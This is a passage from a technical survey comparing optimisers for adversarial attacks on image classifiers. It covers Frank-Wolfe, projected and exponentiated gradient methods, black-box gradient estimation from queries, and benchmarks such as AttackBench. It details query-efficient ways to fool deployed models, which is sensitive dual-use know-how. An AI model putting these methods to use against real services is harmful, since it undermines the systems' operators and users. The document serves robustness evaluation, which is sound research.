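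Attacks are unlikely to reach this worst case, which assumes about d stored corners, because an attack of 100 steps adds at most 100. Under ℓ∞, a corner for a 224 × 224 image takes 0.6 megabytes in single precision, so 100 corners take 60 megabytes, and a batch of 100 images takes 6 gigabytes. One bit per value is enough to store which end of its interval the value is at, which cuts the batch's total to about 0.2 gigabytes. Under ℓ1, without the box, a corner can be stored as one position and a sign.

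Garber and Meshi's method avoids the list by finding the corner to move away from with a second call to the oracle, restricted to corners that could be part of the current point. This is easy under ℓ∞ because values already at an end of their interval stay there, and every other value goes to whichever end raises the loss. As with other away-step methods, the fast convergence guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks.

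### Settings to tune

An attack that needs tuning has to run several times, and this can cost much more than any projection.

| Method | Settings besides the limit and number of steps |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient with fixed steps | Step size |
| Auto-PGD | None |
| Frank-Wolfe with the standard step size | None |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum, as in Chen and colleagues' attack | Step size, momentum weight |
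| Nuclear-norm Frank-Wolfe | Smoothness constant L |
| Signed exponentiated gradient | Step size, unless it adapts |
| Exponentiated update with an elastic-net penalty | β and two penalty weights |

Wu and colleagues tried four step sizes for projected gradient descent, while their Frank-Wolfe attack used a standard decreasing step size and one value of γ throughout. With the best of the four step sizes, projected gradient descent converged slightly faster than Frank-Wolfe. But four trial runs take four times as much computation as one, so Frank-Wolfe needs less computation overall unless the attack covers enough images for the faster convergence to make up for the tuning.

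### Predicting the gradient

For ordinary norms, the only way to make a step much faster is to reduce the computation done in the model. Some training methods already reuse the gradient that the weight update needs, or limit most of the backward computation to the first layer. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, omit the backward pass from the attack altogether. They first record a model's activations at an intermediate layer, along with the true input gradients, for a set of training examples. They then fit a linear regression to predict the gradient's direction from the activations. During the attack, the forward pass can stop at that layer.

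Ciosek and colleagues tested this on language models, perturbing the numerical vectors that represent the input text. For a one-step sign attack on one model, the number of successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, but the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. The advantage shrinks as the number of steps grows, and they suspect this is because the prediction errors accumulate. With ten steps on the same model, successful attacks per second rose only from 0.18 to 0.25, and the success rate fell from 35.6% to 3.9%.

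Training the predictor also takes time. In one experiment, the predictor saved as much time as its training took only after between 1,280 and 2,113 examples had been attacked. A new model or a different kind of input may need a new predictor.

Successes per second is a reasonable measure when the goal is to generate many adversarial examples, for instance to train on, but a poor one for estimating robustness, which depends on the result for every input. A search for the smallest perturbation also needs many accurate steps near the decision boundary, where prediction seems weakest.

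If predicted gradients became accurate enough for such searches, the time spent on the constraint would matter again. In the one-step experiment, prediction made each attempt about twelve times as fast. The same speed-up on the Vision Transformer would cut the 6.8 milliseconds to less than 0.6, while sorting would still take 0.15 milliseconds.

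## Attacks without access to gradients

Predicting a gradient from a model's activations still requires access to the inside of the model. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the scores the model gives each class, an approach called zeroth-order optimisation. The steps that enforce the constraint stay the same, but each iteration takes many queries (forward passes), and the estimated gradient is mostly noise.

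### Estimating a gradient from scores

As before, f(δ) is the loss at x + δ and g is its gradient. The attacker picks a random direction u and a small probe length h, then queries the model on both sides of the current perturbation. The symmetric difference

s = (f(δ + hu) − f(δ − hu)) / 2h

approximates g·u, the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying s by u gives a vector, and averaging this vector over b random directions gives the estimate q. Chen and colleagues either draw each entry of u from a standard normal distribution, or draw u from the unit sphere and multiply the result by d, the number of coordinates.

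In the two-feature example, g is (−3, −4). Let each entry of u be 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the signs agree, the slope is −7 or 7, and the estimate is (−7, −7) either way. If they differ, the estimate is (1, −1). Neither estimate is close to g, but their average is g.

On a curved loss, the average estimate is the gradient of a smoothed loss, so a shorter probe reduces the bias. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that if the probe is too short, noise in the system can swamp the difference between the two scores. Chen and colleagues report h = 0.01 for both kinds of direction. On an ImageNet image, this typically changes each value by about 0.01 when the direction has normal entries, but only 0.00002 when it is drawn from the unit sphere. Both versions worked about equally well, so the probe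 length seems to matter little when the scores are precise. But a service that accepts only 8-bit images would round the shorter probe away.

### Why the noise grows with the number of coordinates

Suppose that the entries of u are random signs and the loss is nearly linear over the probe. Entry i of an estimate from one direction is then

uᵢ(g·u) = gᵢ + Σ gⱼuᵢuⱼ

where the sum covers every coordinate j except i. The first term is the correct value, and the sum is noise from all the other coordinates. The noise has mean zero and variance ‖g‖₂² − gᵢ². Adding this up over d entries and averaging over b directions gives an expected squared error of

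(d − 1)‖g‖₂² / b

Sampling from the unit sphere gives the same result, and normally distributed entries give d + 1 instead of d − 1. This error remains even when the probe length h is almost zero.

An Inception V3 input has d = 268,203 dimensions. With 25 directions, the error in the gradient estimate is about 100 times as long as the gradient. If all gradient entries have the same size, the estimate gets only about 50.4% of their signs right. Averaging 7,550 directions would raise this to 57%. On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, averaging 572 directions gets about 80% right.

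Probing one coordinate at a time avoids the random noise but takes 2d queries, or 536,406 for a single ImageNet gradient. An attack can succeed with much worse estimates because, over hundreds of thousands of values, the loss still falls considerably if slightly more than half of the signs are correct.

### How the three methods use the estimate

Liu and colleagues present the zeroth-order versions of the three methods side by side. Each replaces the gradient g with an estimate q, then proceeds as usual by projecting, taking a mirror descent step or calling the linear minimisation oracle. The methods differ in how well they average out the noise in q.

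Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the Frank-Wolfe oracle returns (0.3, 0.3) for the first estimate in the example, (−7, −7), and (−0.3, 0.3) for the second, (1, −1). The average of these corners is (0, 0.3), where the margin is still 0.8. If the attack averages the estimates first, it gets (−3, −4), and the oracle returns (0.3, 0.3), where the margin is −0.1. The oracle uses only the sign of each entry, so averaging the corners lets a large entry and a small one of opposite sign, such as −7 and 1, cancel out.

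Momentum averages the estimates before the oracle call. Projected gradient descent with sign steps has the same problem and the same remedy. Raw gradient steps add up the estimates themselves, at least until a projection alters the sum. Exponentiated gradient adds them up in the exponent, so after the two estimates the two weights have grown by factors of e^(6η) and e^(8η), the same as after two steps with the true gradient. However, it needs a small η because a single noisy entry can be far larger than the true one.

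Liu and colleagues compare four zeroth-order attacks on six ImageNet images with Inception V3. They report the number of queries until the first success and the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation at that point, which give these medians and means:

| Attack | Median queries | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | 180 | 85.8 |
| Mirror descent | 460 | 23.7 |
| Projected sign steps | 1,680 | 39.8 |
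| Adaptive momentum | 2,245 | 6.1 |

On every image, projected gradient descent used the fewest queries and adaptive momentum found the smallest perturbation. Different step lengths would also produce this pattern, since long steps cross the decision boundary early and land far beyond it. With the squared Euclidean distance, mirror descent is the same method as projected gradient descent, so the gap between the first two rows may reflect their settings.

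### Frank-Wolfe against two other attacks

Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks with the same models, numbers of images and ℓ∞ limits as in their white-box tests, allowing at most 50,000 queries per image. NES-PGD takes projected gradient steps using an estimator of the same form as their normal-entry version. The Bandit attack reuses its gradient estimate from one step in the next, and also uses the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients.

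| Attack | MNIST: success | Queries | ImageNet: success | Queries | Queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES-PGD | 96.8% | 5,349 | 88.0% | 26,303 | 23,065 |
| Bandit | 86.1% | 8,689 | 72.0% | 27,173 | 18,295 |
| Frank-Wolfe, sphere | 99.9% | 1,133 | 97.2% | 15,424 | 14,431 |
| Frank-Wolfe, normal | 99.9% | 1,144 | 98.4% | 15,099 | 14,532 |

Frank-Wolfe had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries. It was also the fastest, taking 51 seconds per ImageNet image with normal entries, compared with 85 for NES-PGD and 149 for Bandit.

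The averages over all images count each failure as 50,000 queries, so failures account for about half of Bandit's ImageNet average. Bandit was the quickest attack on easy images but fell behind even NES-PGD on hard ones. In *Prior Convictions* (2018), which introduced Bandit, it failed about a sixth as often as NES and used around half as many queries in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception V3. Chen and colleagues suspect that Bandit's assumptions about gradients are less accurate when the attack must reach a particular class.

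Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can make a stronger attack look less efficient, because it also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) therefore also compares attacks on the images where NES succeeded. In one test, Bandit averaged 1,877 queries over all its successes but 520 on those images, compared with 2,872 for NES.

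The experiment can't show whether Frank-Wolfe itself is responsible for the better results. Chen and colleagues tuned four settings for their own attack (the step size, the momentum weight, b and h) over a grid of 1,800 combinations. For the other two attacks, they tuned only the learning rate and took the remaining settings from the original papers. On ImageNet they chose a momentum weight of 0.999, compared with 0.9 in the white-box attack, and they list no momentum setting for NES-PGD. Momentum accounted for most of the reduction in white-box iterations, so it could well account for much of the reduction in queries. The natural test would be to run NES-PGD with an equally high momentum weight.

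The published algorithm also starts the momentum average at the first gradient estimate. An average ImageNet attack took about 302 iterations of 50 queries each, so the first estimate would still have a weight of 0.999³⁰², or 74%, at the end. The attack would then move toward nearly the same, almost random corner in every iteration, which is hard to reconcile with its 98.4% success rate. The code may instead have started the average at zero, which would weight all the estimates almost equally. The average would be small, but this wouldn't matter because the oracle uses only its signs.

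None of these results concern the smallest perturbation. The black-box comparison doesn't include distortions. Frank-Wolfe's first step on ImageNet went 80% of the way to a corner of the constraint set, which changes most values by 0.04, about twice the average distortion of the white-box attack. An attacker searching for a minimum by bisection would need roughly 150,000 queries for ten runs, and more if some runs failed.

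### Theory and practice

Chen and colleagues prove that the expected Frank-Wolfe gap again falls in proportion to 1/√T. Their theorem uses b = Td directions per step and a probe length of 1/(d√T). It needs this many directions because the error of each gradient estimate is proportional to √(d/b) and has to shrink as fast as 1/√T.

The total over T steps is T²d directions. For T = 10 on an ImageNet image, this is about 27 million, and each direction takes two queries. The experiments used 25 directions per step, about 7,550 in total for an average image.

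Even with 27 million directions, the theorem gives a weak guarantee. It limits the gap after ten steps to about 2,800, using the same illustrative values as before (L = 1 and an initial excess loss of 10), a gradient bound G of 1 and no momentum. Momentum makes the bound worse, as in the white-box theorem, because it raises the constant C from 3 to 2,001 when β = 0.999.

The proof also contains a slip. It bounds the gradient's length by G + LD, where G bounds the gradient at an all-zero input and D is the diameter of the feasible set. This requires every image to be within D of the zero input, but D is about 52 here, and an ImageNet image can have a Euclidean length of up to 518. The proof works if G instead bounds the gradient at the original image.

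The bounds that Liu and colleagues collect show the same dependence on b. For non-convex losses, the bound for projected gradient descent contains a term proportional to d/b, which more iterations can't reduce. The bound for Frank-Wolfe contains d√T/b, which grows with the number of iterations T unless b grows too.

### Exponentiated updates with random signs

The dimension matters much less if only the largest error in any entry counts. *Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives* (Shao and Albayrak, 2022) builds on this idea with a method that combines the entropy-like function for signed numbers with gradient estimates from random signs.

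By Hölder's inequality, an error e in the gradient g changes the linear estimate for a perturbation δ by at most ‖e‖∞‖δ‖₁. If δ has a small ℓ1 norm, it is enough to keep the largest entry of e small. After averaging over m directions, each entry of e has a variance of at most ‖g‖₂²/m. The square of the largest entry is typically only about 2 ln d times this variance, whereas the squared Euclidean error is the sum of all d squared entries. For an ImageNet image, d is 268,203 and 2 ln d is about 25. Shao and Albayrak prove a bound with larger constants, which gives a factor of about 650.

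Random signs suit this measure because the largest entry of u in absolute value is always 1. With normal entries, this value grows slowly with d, and an earlier analysis that used them has an extra factor of (ln d)². The method uses one-sided differences, f(δ + hu) − f(δ), so all m directions can share the query at δ.

The number of queries needed to bring the gradient mapping below τ is proportional to (ln d)/τ⁴, compared with d/τ⁴ for projected gradient descent with a penalty. For ten steps at ImageNet size, the theorem sets m to about 1,305 directions per step, or 13,050 in total. That total isn't directly comparable to the 27 million for Frank-Wolfe, because the two theorems bound different measures. The advantage depends on a small ℓ1 norm, so, as with the convex guarantees, it largely disappears under an ℓ∞ limit.

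Frank-Wolfe can also achieve the logarithmic dependence on d that exponentiated gradient has, because its proof works in any norm. Under an ℓ1 limit, with random sign vectors as directions and the error measured by its largest coordinate instead of its Euclidean length, it also needs a number of directions per step proportional to T ln d. The theorem for the Frank-Wolfe attack has a factor of d because it uses the Euclidean length.

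### Experiments on sparse changes

Shao and Albayrak tested their method on the two tasks from the white-box experiments: changing a prediction with a sparse, penalised perturbation, and supporting it with a small part of the image. They used 200 MNIST images with a LeNet and 200 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet20, and every method used 200 directions per step. The baseline was projected gradient descent with the same penalties and normal directions.

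On MNIST, the exponentiated methods were clearly ahead for the first 50 iterations, and they reached the best final values when the goal was to change the prediction. When the goal was to support it, the baseline ended slightly ahead of the exponentiated version with a fixed step size but behind the adaptive one. The exponentiated methods had a larger advantage on CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many coordinates, as the theory suggests. The adaptive version needed no tuning and converged as fast as the tuned one.

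The settings in these runs are closer to their theorem's than those in the Frank-Wolfe attacks are, but still far from it. On CIFAR-10, 200 directions per step match the theorem's setting for only about two steps. The comparison also changes both the update and the distribution of the directions, so it doesn't separate their effects. Like the white-box comparison, it tracks only the whole penalised objective.

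In the extended version, Shao and colleagues added more baselines and a smoother loss. One baseline was their own accelerated exponentiated method, designed for convex problems. On both MNIST tasks, it quickly converged to a saddle point and the other methods overtook it. Acc-ZOM, an accelerated method by other researchers, did well on MNIST but failed to converge on CIFAR-10 with any of the four settings tried.

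Shao and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise by correcting each new estimate with the change since the previous point. In theory this lowers the number of queries from ln d/τ⁴ to about (ln d)²/τ³, but it did not clearly help in practice. They suggest that the noise in the largest entry was already low, and that the non-smooth loss may also have contributed. Another variant moves only part of the way to the point the mirror step returns, as Frank-Wolfe does with its oracle's output. It performed much like the others on most tasks.

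A 2025 paper on black-box constraints, *Mirror Descent Linearized Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Nonconvex Constrained Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization*, also uses random signs and includes an MNIST attack among its tests. Its bounds have one term for the noise in the estimate and another for the smoothness of the mirror map, so one must consider the noise when choosing the distance.

### Correcting an estimate instead of replacing it

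Under a constraint, the gradient usually stays large even at the solution, so fresh estimates stay noisy to the end. Ye, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization*, address this by keeping a running estimate r and correcting only its mistakes:

r ← r + Σ (sⱼ − r·uⱼ)uⱼ / (d + b + 1)

Here sⱼ is the measured slope along direction uⱼ, and r·uⱼ is the slope predicted from r. If r already equals the gradient, the correction is zero, whereas momentum would mix in new noise. For a fixed gradient, each update multiplies the expected squared error by 1 − b/(d + b + 1).

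Halving the error therefore takes about 0.69d directions, whatever b is. That is about 1,100 queries for an MNIST image but 370,000 for an ImageNet image, far more than the Frank-Wolfe attack used in total. The correction suits long runs better than a quick attack on one large image.

Ye and colleagues designed the method for losses that average over n examples, as in a universal attack, which looks for one perturbation that fools a model on many images. Sampling the images adds a second source of noise. With some probability, an iteration applies the correction above using all n images. Otherwise, it takes a small sample of images, estimates their gradients at the current and previous points using the same random directions, and updates r by the change.

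The framework needs a number of queries proportional to d^(3/2)√n/τ² to reach a Frank-Wolfe gap of τ, provided that the average loss is much smoother than the individual losses. The attack by Chen and colleagues needs a number proportional to dn/τ⁴. A 2020 method by Huang and colleagues scales better with d, at d√n/τ², but some of its iterations need on the order of nd queries to compute a nearly exact gradient. The new framework needs at most about n√d queries in any iteration.

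The tests used one universal perturbation to attack an MNIST network on 1,131 images of the digit 1, and another to attack a ResNet-18 on 45,628 CIFAR-10 images. The new method had the highest success rate for a given number of queries in both tests, though Huang and colleagues' method was close behind on MNIST. An older Frank-Wolfe method with noisier estimates improved quickly and then stalled. The new method also did best on seven of eight regression and classification problems under ℓ1 limits. Ye and colleagues attribute the exception, a problem with many coordinates, to the method's worse dependence on d.

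All the competitors were Frank-Wolfe methods, so the tests don't show whether projected gradient descent with the same estimator would do as well. The ℓ2 limit is also unusual because it applies to a variable inside a hyperbolic tangent that keeps the pixels valid, rather than to the pixel changes themselves. A given change in that variable changes a mid-grey pixel by about half as much and barely changes a nearly black or white one.

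### Better estimators and random search

Other recent work improves the estimate without changing the constraint step. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) reports an average of about 2,900 iterations to attack an MNIST image, compared with 15,500 for an earlier adaptive method. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reports attacks 5.9 times as fast as with the plain estimator. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) adds curvature information and reports a threefold gain, or fourfold when it also reuses past queries. All three count iterations on MNIST, where the noise is lowest, so the gains may not carry over to large images.

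An attacker may not need to estimate gradients. *Square Attack* (2019) tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the loss. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on three ImageNet models, it had the lowest failure rate and used the fewest queries of the attacks tested, including Bandit. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) also found that it performed much better than Bandit, NES and a zeroth-order sign method. Neither comparison included Frank-Wolfe or exponentiated gradient, so although the Frank-Wolfe attack's 15,100 queries are an improvement over older gradient estimators, they don't show that it beats random search.

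## How the methods are compared fairly

Most published comparisons of these methods change more than the optimiser, so a difference in results can come from something else. A fair comparison keeps five things equal:

- The constraint. Korotkova and Katrutsa list the fast gradient sign method beside their ℓ1 attacks for reference. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, it cut accuracy to 0.44%, while Frank-Wolfe left it at 91.88%. But the first figure is for an ℓ∞ limit, which allows a total change of up to 78.4 in a 784-pixel image, 784 times the ℓ1 limit.
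- The loss. With Auto-PGD, replacing the cross-entropy with the margin helped more than the adaptive step size did.
- The stopping rule. The small distortion of Chen and colleagues' Frank-Wolfe attack on ImageNet depended on stopping at the first success.
- The number of passes through the model. Some versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack take two backward passes per iteration where one would do.
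- The tuning effort. Chen and colleagues tuned their black-box attack far more thoroughly than its competitors.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that library developers often rewrite an attack's code without checking it against the original.

### Three measures, three winners

Even when all of this is equal, the ranking can depend on the measure. Suppose three attacks run on four images that the model classifies correctly. The table gives the size of the perturbation each attack finds for each image.

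| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean | Success at a limit of 0.3 | Iterations to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 50% | 20 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 75% | 10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% | 3 |

Method A has the smallest mean distortion, method B has the highest success rate, and method C uses the fewest iterations. Method C could be an attack that takes very long steps.

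The success rate also depends on the limit. At a limit of 0.2, A succeeds on two of the four images and the others on none. At 0.4, A and C succeed on all four and B on three, so C now beats B.

Mean distortion has a different weakness because papers often average over successes only. If B failed on the fourth image, its mean would fall from 0.33 to 0.27, making the attack look better.

### The robustness curve and the optimality index

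A robustness-perturbation curve avoids choosing a single limit by plotting, for each ε, the share ρ(ε) of test images that the model still classifies correctly when the attack may use perturbations of size up to ε. For attack A, the curve starts at 100% and drops to 75% at 0.10, 50% at 0.15, 25% at 0.35 and 0% at 0.40. The success rate at one limit corresponds to a single point on this curve.

Comparing defences at a single perturbation limit can also mislead. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 limits, and 17 of the defences moved by at least five places as the limit changed.

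To reduce a curve to one number, Cinà and colleagues use the area under it. A smaller area means a stronger attack. They compare it with the area for an ideal attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. Scionis and colleagues call the ideal attack's curve the attack frontier. The optimality index is

(ρ(0) · ε_min − area for the attack) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area for the frontier)

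where ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε_min is the smallest limit at which the frontier reaches zero. All areas run from 0 to ε_min. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of ρ(0) · ε_min, so the index is the area that the attack removes, as a share of the most that all the attacks together can remove. (AttackBench's own papers print ρ(ε_min) in place of ρ(0), which can't be right because the frontier is zero there. Their text describes the correct version.)

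An image with distance d adds to the curve's height until the limit reaches d, so the area is the average of d over all images, counting any distance above ε_min as ε_min. Images that the model misclassifies before any perturbation count as zero.

In the example, the frontier distances are 0.10, 0.15, 0.29 and 0.40, so its area is 0.235 and ε_min is 0.40. Attack A has an area of 0.25, which gives an index of 0.15/0.165, or 91%. B scores 58% and C scores 0%, because C never succeeds below 0.40.

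The index has two limitations. It measures attacks against the best result in the pool, so adding a stronger attack can lower every other score. It is also sensitive to very robust images. Adding a fifth image for which all three attacks need a perturbation of 2.0 raises ε_min to 2.0 and changes the scores to 99%, 95% and 91%, although the results on the first four images stay the same. A gap of one or two points near 100% can therefore correspond to a considerable difference on most images.

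### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench around this index. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original researchers' code. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with one undefended model in each group. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, but left some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 out of the ImageNet tests.

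Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. AttackBench counts the passes with a wrapper around the model. Once an attack has used them up, the wrapper returns the correct answer and a zero gradient, so the search stalls without crashing. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found during the search, so an attack is not penalized for returning a worse one at the end.

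Attacks with a fixed limit ε need a search for the smallest ε that works, and Cinà and colleagues split the 2,000 passes across ten runs for this search. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the limit until an attack succeeds. If the smallest limit that works is 10/255, the first success comes at 16/255 on the fifth run. The other five runs bisect the interval from 8/255 to 16/255, which leaves it 0.25/255 wide.

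The table shows the two best attacks for each norm, with their average optimality index. σ-zero is a gradient attack designed for the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed values.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, Fast Minimum-Norm 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, Fast Minimum-Norm 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, ℓ1 Auto-PGD 90.9% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | Decoupled Direction and Norm 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9% | Decoupled Direction and Norm 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1% |
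| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5% | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD and Fast Minimum-Norm 98.2% |

Auto-PGD does very well for an attack designed for a fixed limit, so bisection is a good way to turn such an attack into a search for the smallest perturbation. Plain projected gradient descent does almost as well, with 93.2% under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

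An attack's score can vary widely between models, which its average doesn't show. Under ℓ2, an augmented Lagrangian attack called ALMA, which adjusts a penalty as it runs, is first or joint first on two of the five CIFAR-10 models, with scores above 98%. But it scores 37.6% on the model that hides its gradients, and it averages about 76% over the five. Decoupled Direction and Norm leads the ranking partly because it never scores below 83.2%.

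The choice of implementation can matter even more. The original ℓ1 Auto-PGD scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the version in the ART library scores about 26%. ART runs five random starts at each limit instead of one, so it uses up its passes before it can try smaller limits. On ImageNet under ℓ2, Auto-PGD scores 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in its original code. One difference is that the library uses the rescaled margin as its loss, while the original uses the cross-entropy. With gaps this large, an optimiser that beats somebody else's implementation of a competitor may not be the better method.

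AttackBench leaves some questions of fairness open. It runs every attack with its default settings, which treats them equally in one sense, but some developers have tuned their defaults much more carefully than others. Attacks that use the same number of passes can also take different amounts of time. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scores 0.7 points more than PDPGD but takes about three times as long, despite using fewer passes.

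AttackBench includes no Frank-Wolfe or exponentiated gradient attacks. PDPGD comes closest, but it applies multiplicative updates only to its penalty weights, not to the perturbation. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about projected gradient methods but none about how the other two compare with them. Adding either would be easy, because AttackBench treats each attack as a black box and doesn't need to rerun the attacks it has already tested.

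### Ensembles of attacks

In the example, attack A scores 91% and attack B 58%. Running both and keeping the smaller perturbation for each image gives the frontier, an index of 100%. Attacks with different weaknesses can be worth combining even if one is much weaker overall. AutoAttack combines four attacks, but it tests one limit at a time and always uses the same four.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for choosing the combination. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, some with two losses. They also run each attack towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where the attack allows it, from five random starting points. Each run can use up to 1,000 passes, which they call queries.

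The method divides a total budget of queries greedily:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider every way of raising one run's allocation to a higher multiple of 100.
3. For each, divide the rise in the average optimality index by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing improves the index.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to choose the allocations and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table shows the number of test models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. The first three result columns compare the index over the whole curve, and the last two compare robust accuracy at the usual limit.

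| Norm | Curve, 4,000 queries | Curve, 8,000 | Curve, 12,000 | Usual limit, 4,000 | Usual limit, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The ℓ2 result is the most convincing. At the usual limits, the ensemble does at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack uses up to 7,006. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble lowers robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack does.

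Under ℓ1, more of the ensemble's advantage comes from extra computation. AutoAttack averages at most 3,682 queries on any of these models at the usual limits. With a similar number of queries, the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on only two of the 13 models. It needs about three times as many queries to do so on ten. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains stronger by an average of 0.2 points at the usual limit.

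The comparison over the whole curve needs some caution because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below those lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Under ℓ∞, many of the differences in the index are about 0.1 points, so this error could change some of the counts. On the other hand, tracing the curve with AutoAttack takes a separate run at every limit, while one run of the ensemble gives the whole curve.

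The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, so it's a safer choice for testing a defence that may mask its gradients.

These ensembles make it hard to name a single best optimiser. Decoupled Direction and Norm leads AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking and was available in the pool, but the ℓ2 ensemble gives it no queries at any of the three budgets. ALMA has a poor average on CIFAR-10, yet it gets 1,000 of the first 4,000 queries. These results don't contradict each other, because the two projects used different models and the newer pool includes APGD_min. But an attack's rank when run alone evidently doesn't determine how much it adds to other attacks. A Frank-Wolfe attack could lose to Auto-PGD on average and still be worth running if it succeeded on images where Auto-PGD fails.

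### The missing three-way test

No published study appears to have tested projected gradient descent, Frank-Wolfe and exponentiated gradient against each other on the same attack problem. Liu and colleagues' primer on zeroth-order optimisation describes black-box versions of all three, but its experiment leaves out Frank-Wolfe.

Bezirganyan and Sergoyan's small study, *A Brief Comparison Between White Box, Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2022), tested the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, Auto-PGD and a Frank-Wolfe attack on one undefended CIFAR-10 model. It doesn't compare the optimisers fairly, because the Frank-Wolfe attack had a Wasserstein limit while the others had ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limits. The Frank-Wolfe attack took 338 seconds compared with 50 for projected gradient descent, but the constraint may explain the difference. The success rates don't distinguish the optimisers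 either, because Frank-Wolfe and both projected gradient attacks under ℓ∞ reached the target class every time at their best limits. Wu and colleagues, who designed that Frank-Wolfe attack, had already compared it with projected gradient descent under the same Wasserstein limit and found little difference.

The comparisons that do exist cover two of the three pairs:

| Study | Methods | Constraint or penalty | Main obstacle to a fair comparison |
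|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, white-box | Projected gradient, Frank-Wolfe | ℓ∞ limit | Very different step lengths |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Projected gradient, Frank-Wolfe | ℓ1 limit | Only one step-size schedule for Frank-Wolfe |
| Korotkova and Katrutsa | Projected gradient, Frank-Wolfe | ℓ1 limit | Unknown step rule for projected gradient |
| Wu and colleagues | Projected gradient, Frank-Wolfe | Wasserstein limit | More tuning for projected gradient |
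| Sriramanan and colleagues | Projected gradient, Frank-Wolfe | ℓ∞ limit | Winner depends on the number of steps |
| Shao and Albayrak, black-box | Projected gradient, exponentiated gradient | Elastic-net penalty | Different random directions |
| Biswas and colleagues | Projected gradient, exponentiated gradient | Weights on text tokens | Extra components in one attack |

Frank-Wolfe against exponentiated gradient is the pair that nobody seems to have tested.

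The missing experiment would best use an ℓ1 limit, because the three methods differ most there. Each attack would start from the original image, use the margin as its loss and keep pixel values in the valid range at every step. To stay in that range, projected gradient descent would use Croce and Hein's exact projection, and Frank-Wolfe would use the greedy oracle instead of the one-value version. Signed exponentiated gradient would need an exact projection onto the intersection of the ℓ1 ball and the valid pixel range.

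Each method would then get the same number of tuning trials on a separate set of images. The final test would use AttackBench's 2,000 passes and search over ε for each method. The researchers could record the smallest successful perturbation for every image and use these values to plot all three curves. They could also add the two new attacks to the ensemble pool and check whether the greedy method allocates any queries to them.
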